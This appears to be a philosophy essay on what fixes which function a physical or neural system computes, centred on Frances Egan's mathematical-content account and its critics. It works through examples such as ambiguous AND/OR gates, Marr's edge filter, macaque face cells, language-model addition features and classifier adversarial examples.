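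The test doesn't refute Coelho Mollo or Fresco and Miłkowski. They can say that both networks perform the same computation, as can anyone who identifies computations with isomorphism classes. Dewhurst can agree if the chips are physically alike. But all of them must then accept that neither "multiplies" nor "adds" describes what the network computes. Curtis-Trudel can say that each team has good reasons for its own scheme. The test doesn't refute the appeal to distal functions or the semantic view either, because both already rely on facts outside the machine.

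The source of the data and the use of the network can also differ. Suppose the first team gives a copy of its network to the second, which uses it to add. If the source of the examples fixes the function, the copy multiplies and the second team misreads it, but if current use fixes the function, the copy adds. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf require both a suitable history and a suitable use. This seems to imply that the copy computes neither function at first, though it may acquire the function of adding if the new use continues and proves beneficial.

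### Packing pebbles

Using a network to add need not depend on what its outputs mean. Suppose that each team builds its network into a packing machine. The first machine receives one to four equal heaps of pebbles, with one to four pebbles in each. It packs them into boxes of five and must first remove any that would be left over. Sensors switch on one input unit for the number of heaps and another for the number of pebbles in each. Each output unit opens a hatch that lets out a fixed number of pebbles. Three heaps of four make 12 pebbles, so the network has to let out two, and the other ten fill two boxes.

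The second machine receives two heaps of up to three pebbles each and packs them into boxes of four. With heaps of three and two, it fills one box with four of the five pebbles and lets out the remaining one. The same input and output units are active in both machines, but the active output unit opens a hatch for two pebbles in the first machine and a hatch for one in the second.

The sensors and hatches give us a reason to say that the first network multiplies modulo 5 and the second adds modulo 4. These are facts about numbers of pebbles and what causes what, and they don't depend on a reader or on a convention that a unit stands for two. Curtis-Trudel could add that even pebbles have a number only relative to a choice of what to count, but that choice doesn't give the machine content either.

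If the active unit makes the shape "2" appear on a screen, the wiring explains why that shape appears but not why it names a number. A numeral names a number only if a community uses it that way, as in Rescorla's case of the two societies.

### A duplicate with no history

Suppose a random-number generator produces exactly the weights that the two teams ended up with, but nobody has trained this network on any examples. On Dewhurst's view, the lack of training makes no difference, because the physical behaviour is the same. Curtis-Trudel can still apply either scheme. On an account that requires a history of selection, however, the duplicate has no function and so computes nothing.

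Fresco, Artiga and Wolf accept a consequence of this kind. Shagrir asked them about a plankton in which a new part appears by chance, physically identical to one that evolved in other plankton to use the light system's output as an OR. They reply that the two animals' light systems differ in what they compute, although the animals are physically the same. The plankton with the new part can acquire the missing function later if the part keeps using the output in a way that helps the animal survive.

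That is harder to accept for the packing machine. If we install the random duplicate, it releases the right number of pebbles from the start, and if a hatch jammed we would immediately say that something had gone wrong. Piccinini's notion of function fits this case better, because it depends on a part's stable contribution to the goals of a larger system and doesn't require a history of selection. But the contribution must be stable, so it remains unclear whether the duplicate already has a function when it fills its first box.

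An ordinary copy is less of a problem than a random duplicate. Most networks in use are copies of a file of weights, run on chips that took no part in the training. But the copy exists because the original did well in training, much as an animal has its heart because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The random duplicate is also a problem for defenders of the semantic view if they think content depends on history, since its states would then have no content to select a function.

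### When is a fact about the surroundings semantic?

Defenders of the semantic view may say that the pebbles reintroduce semantic content, because the unit that lets out two pebbles represents that two are left over. Whether they are right depends on when a fact about a system's surroundings counts as semantic. A reasonable criterion is that such a fact is semantic only if it concerns what stands for what, or if it allows for misrepresentation, in which a state presents something as being so when it isn't.

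By this criterion, a designer's decision that a unit will stand for 2 is a semantic fact, and so is the users' practice of reading the shape "2" as a number. The wire from the unit to the hatch isn't semantic, because if it breaks, too few pebbles come out but nothing false has been represented. The loss, which measures how far an output is from its target, isn't semantic either. Fresco and Miłkowski allow that the way a larger system treats a gate's digits might count as "innocuous" semantics, but it doesn't meet this criterion unless the digits also stand for something.

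Teleological functions are harder to classify because they do allow for failure. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf say that the plankton's light system miscomputes if the plankton rises in complete darkness. A heart that stops has failed in the same sense, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. So the possibility of failure doesn't by itself make a fact semantic.

Suppose that a diver's lamp shines on both receptors at night, and the plankton rises and finds no food. Its light system did what it normally does in bright light, so it didn't miscompute. A defender of the semantic view might say that the system falsely represented food above, while an opponent might say only that it worked normally in unusual conditions. We can explain why the system computes AND without deciding between them, because the explanation depends only on the fact that rising in bright light, and not otherwise, has helped plankton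 to feed. Fresco's rodent example comes closer to involving semantic content. Fresco says that seeds, and not merely things that look like seeds, should normally cause the visual signal, which makes it natural to treat a response to a fake seed as a mistake about what is there.

Shagrir could reject the criterion, since in his examples a state's content is whatever the state correlates with, and a correlation can't be false. But a notion of content that broad would also cover the sensors and hatches of the packing machines. If content must be the kind of thing that can be false, then whether a network needs it depends partly on what the network's outputs do. A packing machine can remove the wrong number of pebbles even if nothing stands for a number, but a network that only displays numerals can get a sum wrong only if those numerals stand for numbers.

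## Whether Egan's purely mathematical account survives

Frances Egan agrees with defenders of the semantic view that a theory of computation assigns content to a system's states, but she includes only mathematical content in the theory and treats specific content as a gloss. Her theory identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, so the ambiguous gate is a harder problem for her than for Dewhurst, who leaves out truth values altogether.

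### A filter that finds edges

Egan often illustrates her account with a filter from David Marr's theory of early vision. The filter receives the brightness at each point of the image on the retina. It smooths the image by averaging over nearby points, and then measures how the rate of change in brightness itself changes. Mathematicians call this combination the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Along a single row of points, and without the smoothing, it comes down to

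output = left neighbour − 2 × middle point + right neighbour

If the brightnesses along the row are 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 6, the outputs for the four points with two neighbours are 0, 4, −4 and 0. The output changes sign where the brightness jumps, and on Marr's theory the visual system uses these sign changes to find edges.

On Egan's account, brain tissue computes this function if we can group the tissue's states and pair the groups with numbers so that states paired with a given set of brightnesses always lead to a state paired with the correct output for those brightnesses.

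Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, calls the full explanation of an ability such as vision the "theory proper". It specifies the mathematical function, the algorithms for computing it, the structures they maintain and the processes that operate on those structures. Its ecological component consists of facts about the surroundings that explain why computing the function is useful. In our world, sharp changes in brightness that occur at several scales usually correspond to something physical, such as the boundary of an object. The filter would compute the same function in a world without this correspondence, but computing it wouldn't help an animal see.

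Marr gave the name EDGE to a structure that results from this processing. Egan points out that he could have called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17" without changing the theory. In her view, saying that the structure represents edges is shorthand for the ecological facts and reminds readers that the theory is about seeing.

Egan treats specific content as a gloss mainly because theorists choose it partly to suit their purposes. When a frog snaps at a fly, a biologist interested in the frog's place in its environment might say that a state in its brain represents a fly. Someone studying how the frog's visual system works might say that the state represents a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks no natural relation between the state and the world makes only one of these descriptions correct. Mathematical content is different, she argues, because the filter computes the same function wherever we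 put it, and a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different mechanism.

### Real vehicles and mathematical mistakes

Although Egan treats specific content as a gloss, she thinks the vehicles are real. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she compares them to genes. Molecular biologists group stretches of chemistry by their power to produce proteins and ignore many other chemical differences, and nobody concludes that genes are fictions. Vehicles need not look like symbols. A pattern of activation across the hidden units of a neural network can be a vehicle if it plays a causal role in the ability the theory explains.

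The main example in Egan (2017), *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, is a brainstem network that stores eye position. People can hold their eyes still for 20 seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must store the position. According to a model by Sebastian Seung, the network adds up the brief signals that accompany each eye movement. After movements of 10 degrees right, 4 left and 3 right, it should settle into the state for 9 degrees right. Only the state of the whole network corresponds to a position, and the network has no separate input and output units.

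This example also shows what Egan uses mathematical content for. Suppose the person is drunk and the network settles into the state for 8 degrees. We can say in purely physical terms that the usual transition didn't happen. But Egan argues that we can't say the network got a sum wrong unless we have paired its states with numbers.

### The same addition features in different tasks

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan suggests that each of the senses might have its own copy of Marr's filter. The copies would perform the same computation even though one served vision and another hearing. Egan was speculating about brains, but interpretability researchers have found something like this inside a language model.

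In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute network trained to reproduce the model's internal activity with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. Some features became active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and they favoured answers ending in 5. The same features were active outside explicit sums, including when the model completed citations and tables of figures. A citation can require addition because journals number their volumes. If a journal has published one volume a year, starting in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36.

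The numbers represent years, volumes or measurements, depending on the task, but it is natural to say that the same machinery performs the same addition in every task. A theory that counted a separate computation for each kind of quantity would leave out what they have in common. This is good evidence for Egan's account and against Burge's view that specific content is part of what makes a computation the one it is.

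These examples are weaker evidence against Shagrir, who thinks that new contents change a computation only if they change how we group the states, because none of the examples requires a new grouping. They don't test the labelling either, since the model writes sums, citations and tables with the same decimal digits. A defender of the semantic view could add that the features represent numbers in all three tasks. Egan would agree, because that content is mathematical.

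### Adding presidents

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, the philosopher Marco Facchin argues that mathematical content has the same defects that led Egan to treat specific content as a gloss. He imagines a device that adds whole numbers from 1 to 9. We could pair its states with American presidents instead of numbers, and the device would then take Jackson, the seventh president, and Harrison, the ninth, to Lincoln, the sixteenth. The states themselves are the same under both interpretations, so Facchin asks what makes one of them represent the number seven and not Andrew Jackson.

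He also describes a case in which we know the function but not the contents. An inverter computes NOT whichever of its two digits means "true", so knowing that it computes NOT doesn't tell us which digit that is. Putting a gate into a larger system doesn't settle which function the gate computes. If we connect the AND/OR gate to an inverter, the combination computes NAND under one labelling and NOR under the other, and we can relabel any further machinery in the same way.

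Facchin thinks this makes Egan's account circular. Egan says that a device computes addition when its states represent numbers that stand in the right relation. If we ask why the states represent those numbers, the obvious answer is that we can interpret the device as adding. Egan could avoid the circularity by finding a natural relation between physical states and numbers, but she doubts that there is one.

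According to Shagrir, Egan replies in her 2025 book that such deviant interpretations don't explain anything. Mathematical content is meant to describe the causal organization behind an ability, so an interpretation that doesn't help with this is irrelevant. She argued similarly in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), using the example of a visual system whose states happen to match the movements of the stock market. Without a causal connection to the market, the match is irrelevant to a theory of vision.

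This is a good reply to the presidents example. To predict what the device will do with Jackson and Harrison, we have to know that they were the seventh and ninth presidents, add the numbers, and look up the sixteenth. The list of names adds nothing to our understanding of the device. But the reply works only if one interpretation explains the device better than its rivals. It fails for the gate, because AND and OR are both familiar functions that describe it equally well.

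### One gate and two robot arms

Shagrir argued this point in a 2025 symposium on Egan's book. His example is a gate whose output is high if at least one input is high. It sits inside a robot arm, between a motor and two pressure sensors on the left and right of the gripping surface. In one arrangement, contact produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm. In the other, contact produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm.

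| Sensors pressed | Gate, if contact gives high voltage | Arm | Gate, if contact gives low voltage | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| left only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| right only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| both | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

According to Shagrir, we would explain the first arm's movements by saying that the gate computes OR, and the second arm's by saying that it computes AND. Neither interpretation is deviant, since each explains one of the arms. Because the gate is physically the same in both, something outside it must account for the difference. Shagrir suggests that this is specific content, since high voltages represent pressure in the first arm and low voltages represent it in the second.

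In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan accepts that external facts make the difference but denies that they are semantic. They concern how pressing a sensor affects voltages and how voltages affect the arm. These facts may justify saying that a voltage represents pressure, but this is a gloss on the causal story. She also says that the gate's response to each voltage is an internal fact about it. She concludes that once we specify that response, there is "nothing indeterminate" about the gate's computational description.

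Egan is right that the relevant facts are causal, such as how the packing machines are wired, so the example doesn't show that specific content determines the function.

Her claim about determinacy is less convincing. She says that we can interpret the gate as OR under certain input voltages and as AND under others, which suggests that the two interpretations use different parts of its voltage table, but both use the same four lines. For example, "high, low → high" stands for 1, 0 → 1 in the first interpretation and 0, 1 → 0 in the second. The table is determinate, but it doesn't specify whether the gate computes AND or OR. Egan therefore has to say whether the difference between AND and OR belongs to the theory proper.

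### Letting the surroundings determine the function

If the difference does belong to the theory, Egan could let the wiring around the gate determine which function it computes. She would still not need specific content, and her view would be close to that of philosophers such as Piccinini. But the function would then depend on wide facts about the gate. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan says that Marr's filter would compute its function in any surroundings, including any "internal environment". She would have to withdraw this as a general claim, because moving the gate from one arm to the other would change what it computes.

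Egan could still keep much of her earlier individualism. In 1999, she argued that computational states depend only on the intrinsic physical state of the subject who has them. That claim doesn't cover a gate, which isn't a subject. The sensors and the motor are parts of the robot, so two physically identical robots would compute the same functions, and only the computational identity of a robot's parts would depend on what surrounds them. This compromise is reasonable and fits how engineers identify components by their place in a machine.

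The compromise fails when two complete organisms are physically alike. The imaginary plankton has the same body in water where rising helps it find food and in water where any active movement helps it escape competitors. Egan would have to appeal to the water around the animal to get a different function in each case. Her theory proper includes facts about the environment, but she uses them to explain why a computation is useful, not to determine which computation it is. If those facts also determined the computation, moving an animal could change what its brain computes, which is the result she set out to avoid in 1999.

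The first arm moves if either sensor is pressed and stays still if both are free. If we count contact and movement as 1, its gate computes OR and the second arm's gate computes AND. If we count them as 0, both answers are reversed. So the wiring shows that the gate plays different roles in the two arms, but it doesn't show that either role is OR. Numbers can be easier to settle, because a hatch that lets out two pebbles gives us a reason to pair its unit with 2. A motor gives us no similar reason to pair movement with "true".

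### Putting the labels in the gloss

Egan could instead say that the theory proper doesn't distinguish AND from OR. The voltages and their causal relations would belong to the theory, and the truth values would belong to the gloss, along with edges and flies. This conflicts with her 2018 claim that mathematical content is essential to a mechanism's computational identity, but some of her other work points in this direction. In her precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she writes that there is little point in asking whether neural structures really represent particular vectors. She adds that all attributions of content, including mathematical content, have a pragmatic rationale.

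The best defence of Egan's purely mathematical account is her own comparison with measurement. Orlandi (2026) reports in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that Egan compares mathematical contents to the numbers on a scale. An object that weighs seven grams has a real mass but no special connection with the number seven. The scale is useful because relations among the numbers match relations among the masses.

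The comparison extends to addition and multiplication. We normally measure rods so that their lengths add up when we lay them end to end. We could instead give a rod of x metres the number 2ˣ, so that a 2-metre rod gets 4 and a 3-metre rod gets 8. Laying those two end to end makes a 5-metre rod, whose number is 32, the product of 4 and 8. Nobody would conclude that the rods had two lengths, or that something about their meaning must determine whether they really add or multiply.

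Shagrir objects that if mathematical content is a gloss, then computation is partly a gloss too, which conflicts with Egan's claim that computational structures are as real as written texts and maps. The comparison with measurement answers much of this objection, because mass is real even though its unit is a convention. Orlandi asks whether a mere mapping between numbers and physical states should be called "content". On this option, Egan could agree that it shouldn't and would only have to change her terminology.

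Egan can still account for mathematical mistakes, even though she says that they depend on the interpretation, because relabelling a network's states doesn't turn a mistake into a success. If the eye-position network should be in the state for 9 and drifts to the state for 8.9, it is in the wrong state whatever we pair with the two states. The interpretation changes only the size of the mistake. The network is out by 0.1 if its states stand for the numbers themselves, but its answer is about a fifth too small if they stand for logarithms to base 10. How the network normally works determines which state is the right one, so Egan needs a standard of normal functioning, which the labels don't provide.

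Egan argues that a pocket calculator and a brain can both add, and that knowing this lets us predict how each will behave over a huge range of inputs. If addition belongs only to the gloss, and the theory proper contains only particular physical vehicles and their causal relations, the theory no longer describes what the calculator and the brain have in common, which is a more serious loss.

### Keeping only the pattern

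Egan can avoid that loss by keeping only the part of the mathematics that doesn't depend on labels. Isomorphic functions, such as AND and OR, would then count as one computation.

Marr's filter shows how much this version can still explain. If we read the values 2 and 6 in the row of points as logarithms to base 2, they stand for brightnesses of 4 and 64. Instead of subtracting, the filter now multiplies the two outer brightnesses and divides by the square of the middle one, and its outputs stand for 1, 16, 1/16 and 1. An edge is now where the output passes from above 1 to below 1, which is the same place as before. Explaining how the animal finds edges requires knowing which physical states occur when the brightness jumps, and the theory can specify those states under either reading.

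The same approach explains the robot arms. The theory describes the gate's pattern, in which one type of output occurs only when both inputs are of that type. It also includes the causal facts that link contact to one voltage and movement to another. From these we can work out exactly when each arm will move. The words AND and OR explain nothing further about the movements, so this seems to be Egan's best answer to Shagrir. Facchin's presidents are not a problem for this answer either, because pairing the states with presidents gives the same pattern as pairing them with numbers.

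Egan's account is weaker in this form, because "the brain subtracts vectors" is only a convenient name for a pattern that other operations may share. She values such descriptions because they describe an unknown mechanism with a function that mathematicians already understand. A researcher can still do this by picking a familiar operation from the class, but another familiar one may fit equally well, as with the network that can be described as multiplying modulo 5 or adding modulo 4.

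This version doesn't help with thresholds, because moving a threshold in one of Shagrir's three-range gates turns XOR into OR, and the two functions aren't isomorphic. Egan's realization function is supposed to provide the right grouping, and she says it picks out the causal structure relevant to the ability that the theory explains. But she also says that a mechanism's mathematical description is independent of that ability, which is why the same filter could serve sight or hearing. These claims conflict if a gate has two workable groupings, each relevant to a different ability.

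Egan could reconcile them by saying that the gate has both causal structures, and therefore computes both functions, wherever it is. The ability we want to explain would determine only which function we mention. This keeps the computations real and narrow, and it needs no semantic facts. But she would have to give up the idea that each mechanism has a single function that makes it the mechanism it is. For trained networks this is a smaller loss than it seems, since even very small ones can be consistently described in many ways.

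### Can we find the vehicles without content?

Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that even if the vehicles are real, neuroscientists can't find them without assigning content. An experimenter looks for neural signals that correlate with something of interest, such as the start of a stimulus, and provisionally treats a signal as representing it. Further experiments may lead the experimenter to revise both the content and the vehicle, for example by deciding that the timing of spikes matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells rather than a single one. Mace and Roskies think that excluding content from the theory, when it is so central to building the theory, is only a verbal manoeuvre.

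In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan distinguishes the experimental variable from content. The correlation between a cell's activity and a line on a screen is an objective fact, which she includes in the theory proper. It helps determine what content we assign, but it isn't itself content. She agrees that a provisional content can guide research, as when someone supposes that certain cells represent edges and then looks for the structures involved. But the fact that a description helped us find a vehicle doesn't make it an essential property of the vehicle.

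Egan's position on individuation is stronger than Mace and Roskies's. They accept that a finished theory might describe neural tissue in purely causal language, but object that philosophers of science shouldn't consider only finished theories. That is a fair point about scientific practice, but it doesn't show that content determines what the tissue computes.

Their worry about finding the right vehicles is still serious for Egan, because her realism requires a fact about which vehicles a system has. The addition features show that researchers can find candidate vehicles before assigning contents to them. The substitute network was trained to reproduce the model's activity with few features active at once, and nobody specified what the features should stand for. The researchers worked out what each feature was for afterwards, partly from the texts in which it was active. But they also grouped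 features by hand when the features seemed to have related meanings, and another training method could have produced a different set. So the purely causal part of the procedure found good candidates but did not show that they were the only ones.

### Face cells and the dot product

Johan Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards for what belongs in the theory proper and argues that specific content sometimes meets them. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, bases the case on a study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017), who described every face with 50 numbers. Half of them captured shape, such as the height of the eyes and the width of the face, and half captured appearance, such as the texture of the skin. The response of a face cell depended on a dot product,

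a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

where the x's describe the face and the a's show how strongly the cell responds to each feature. Cells in one group of brain areas responded mainly to shape, and cells in another area responded mainly to appearance. Heemskerk concludes that both kinds of cell compute the same mathematical function and that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they represent.

Whether the two kinds of face cell compute the same function depends on whether we count the weights as part of the function. Suppose a face is described by only two numbers, s for shape and t for appearance. A cell with weights 1 and 0 gives s, and a cell with weights 0 and 1 gives t. Both compute a dot product, but they give different outputs for the same face whenever s and t differ. Similarly, an AND neuron and an OR neuron both compare a weighted sum with zero, but nobody would conclude from this that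 they compute the same function. Egan can therefore distinguish the two kinds of face cell by their mathematics.

If Egan counts only patterns, she should be careful how she counts them. Considered alone, each of the simplified cells copies one input and ignores the other, so swapping the names of the inputs turns the description of one cell into that of the other. But the two cells belong to a system in which both receive the same s and t. If we swap the names throughout the system, one cell still copies the input that the other ignores.

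Heemskerk anticipates the reply that the weights make the functions different, and answers that no mathematical principle explains why a cell has the weights it has, and that we wouldn't understand face recognition without knowing that some of the numbers describe shape. Both points are true, but they don't show that content individuates the computation. Nothing in mathematics explains why a trained neuron has a bias of −1.5 either, yet the bias helps to determine its function. Egan's ecological component can also include the fact that certain inputs vary with the shape of a face.

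Heemskerk uses a thought experiment to argue that a change of content would change the system itself. In it, all faces become flat but each gives off its own sound, and the cells that used to represent shape come to represent sound. If the animal could still recognise faces, the theory of how it did so would have to change, because the cells' weights would now reflect features of sounds. But then the mathematical function has changed along with the content, so Egan can explain the difference without mentioning content. The example would count against her only if two cells had the same weights, inputs and outputs but different computational identities.

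Heemskerk makes a better point about the ecological component. Faces usually occur together with hands, but hands don't explain how anyone recognises a face, so a list of correlations includes too much. Heemskerk would count only what earlier parts of the brain can detect and later parts can use. This restriction is sensible, and Egan could adopt it without treating the result as content, because what a later neuron can use is a causal matter.

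### When a classifier makes a strange mistake

Facchin gives another example of specific content helping to explain behavior, this one from artificial networks. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with small changes that people hardly notice but that cause a network to misclassify it with high confidence. Engineers know the full mathematical function of such a network, yet these mistakes surprised them. Several networks with different weights often misclassify the same altered picture. Facchin infers that mathematical content doesn't explain the pattern of mistakes and that the available explanations rely on what the networks represent.

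Part of the explanation is straightforwardly mathematical, though. Suppose that a network's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and that each weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. If we change every pixel by only 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the score rises by

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2

Many changes too small to see can add up to a large one. Real classifiers aren't simple sums, but similar effects occur in them. Engineers didn't foresee this because they hadn't worked out all the consequences of the function, so their surprise doesn't show that the function fails to explain it.

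Different weights don't imply different functions either. Networks trained on similar pictures can come to respond to similar patterns, and then they will make similar mistakes. One explanation Facchin discusses, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), is that classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the right label but can be reversed by small changes to the picture. Facchin thinks this brings in specific content, because people decide which changes count as small and which features matter. But the correlation between a pattern of pixels and a label is the kind of fact Egan puts in the ecological component.

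Specific content does become necessary when we call the result a mistake. The network computes its function correctly on the altered picture, as on any other. It has made an error only if its output means "tiger" and the picture contains no tiger. For Egan, that judgement is part of the gloss.
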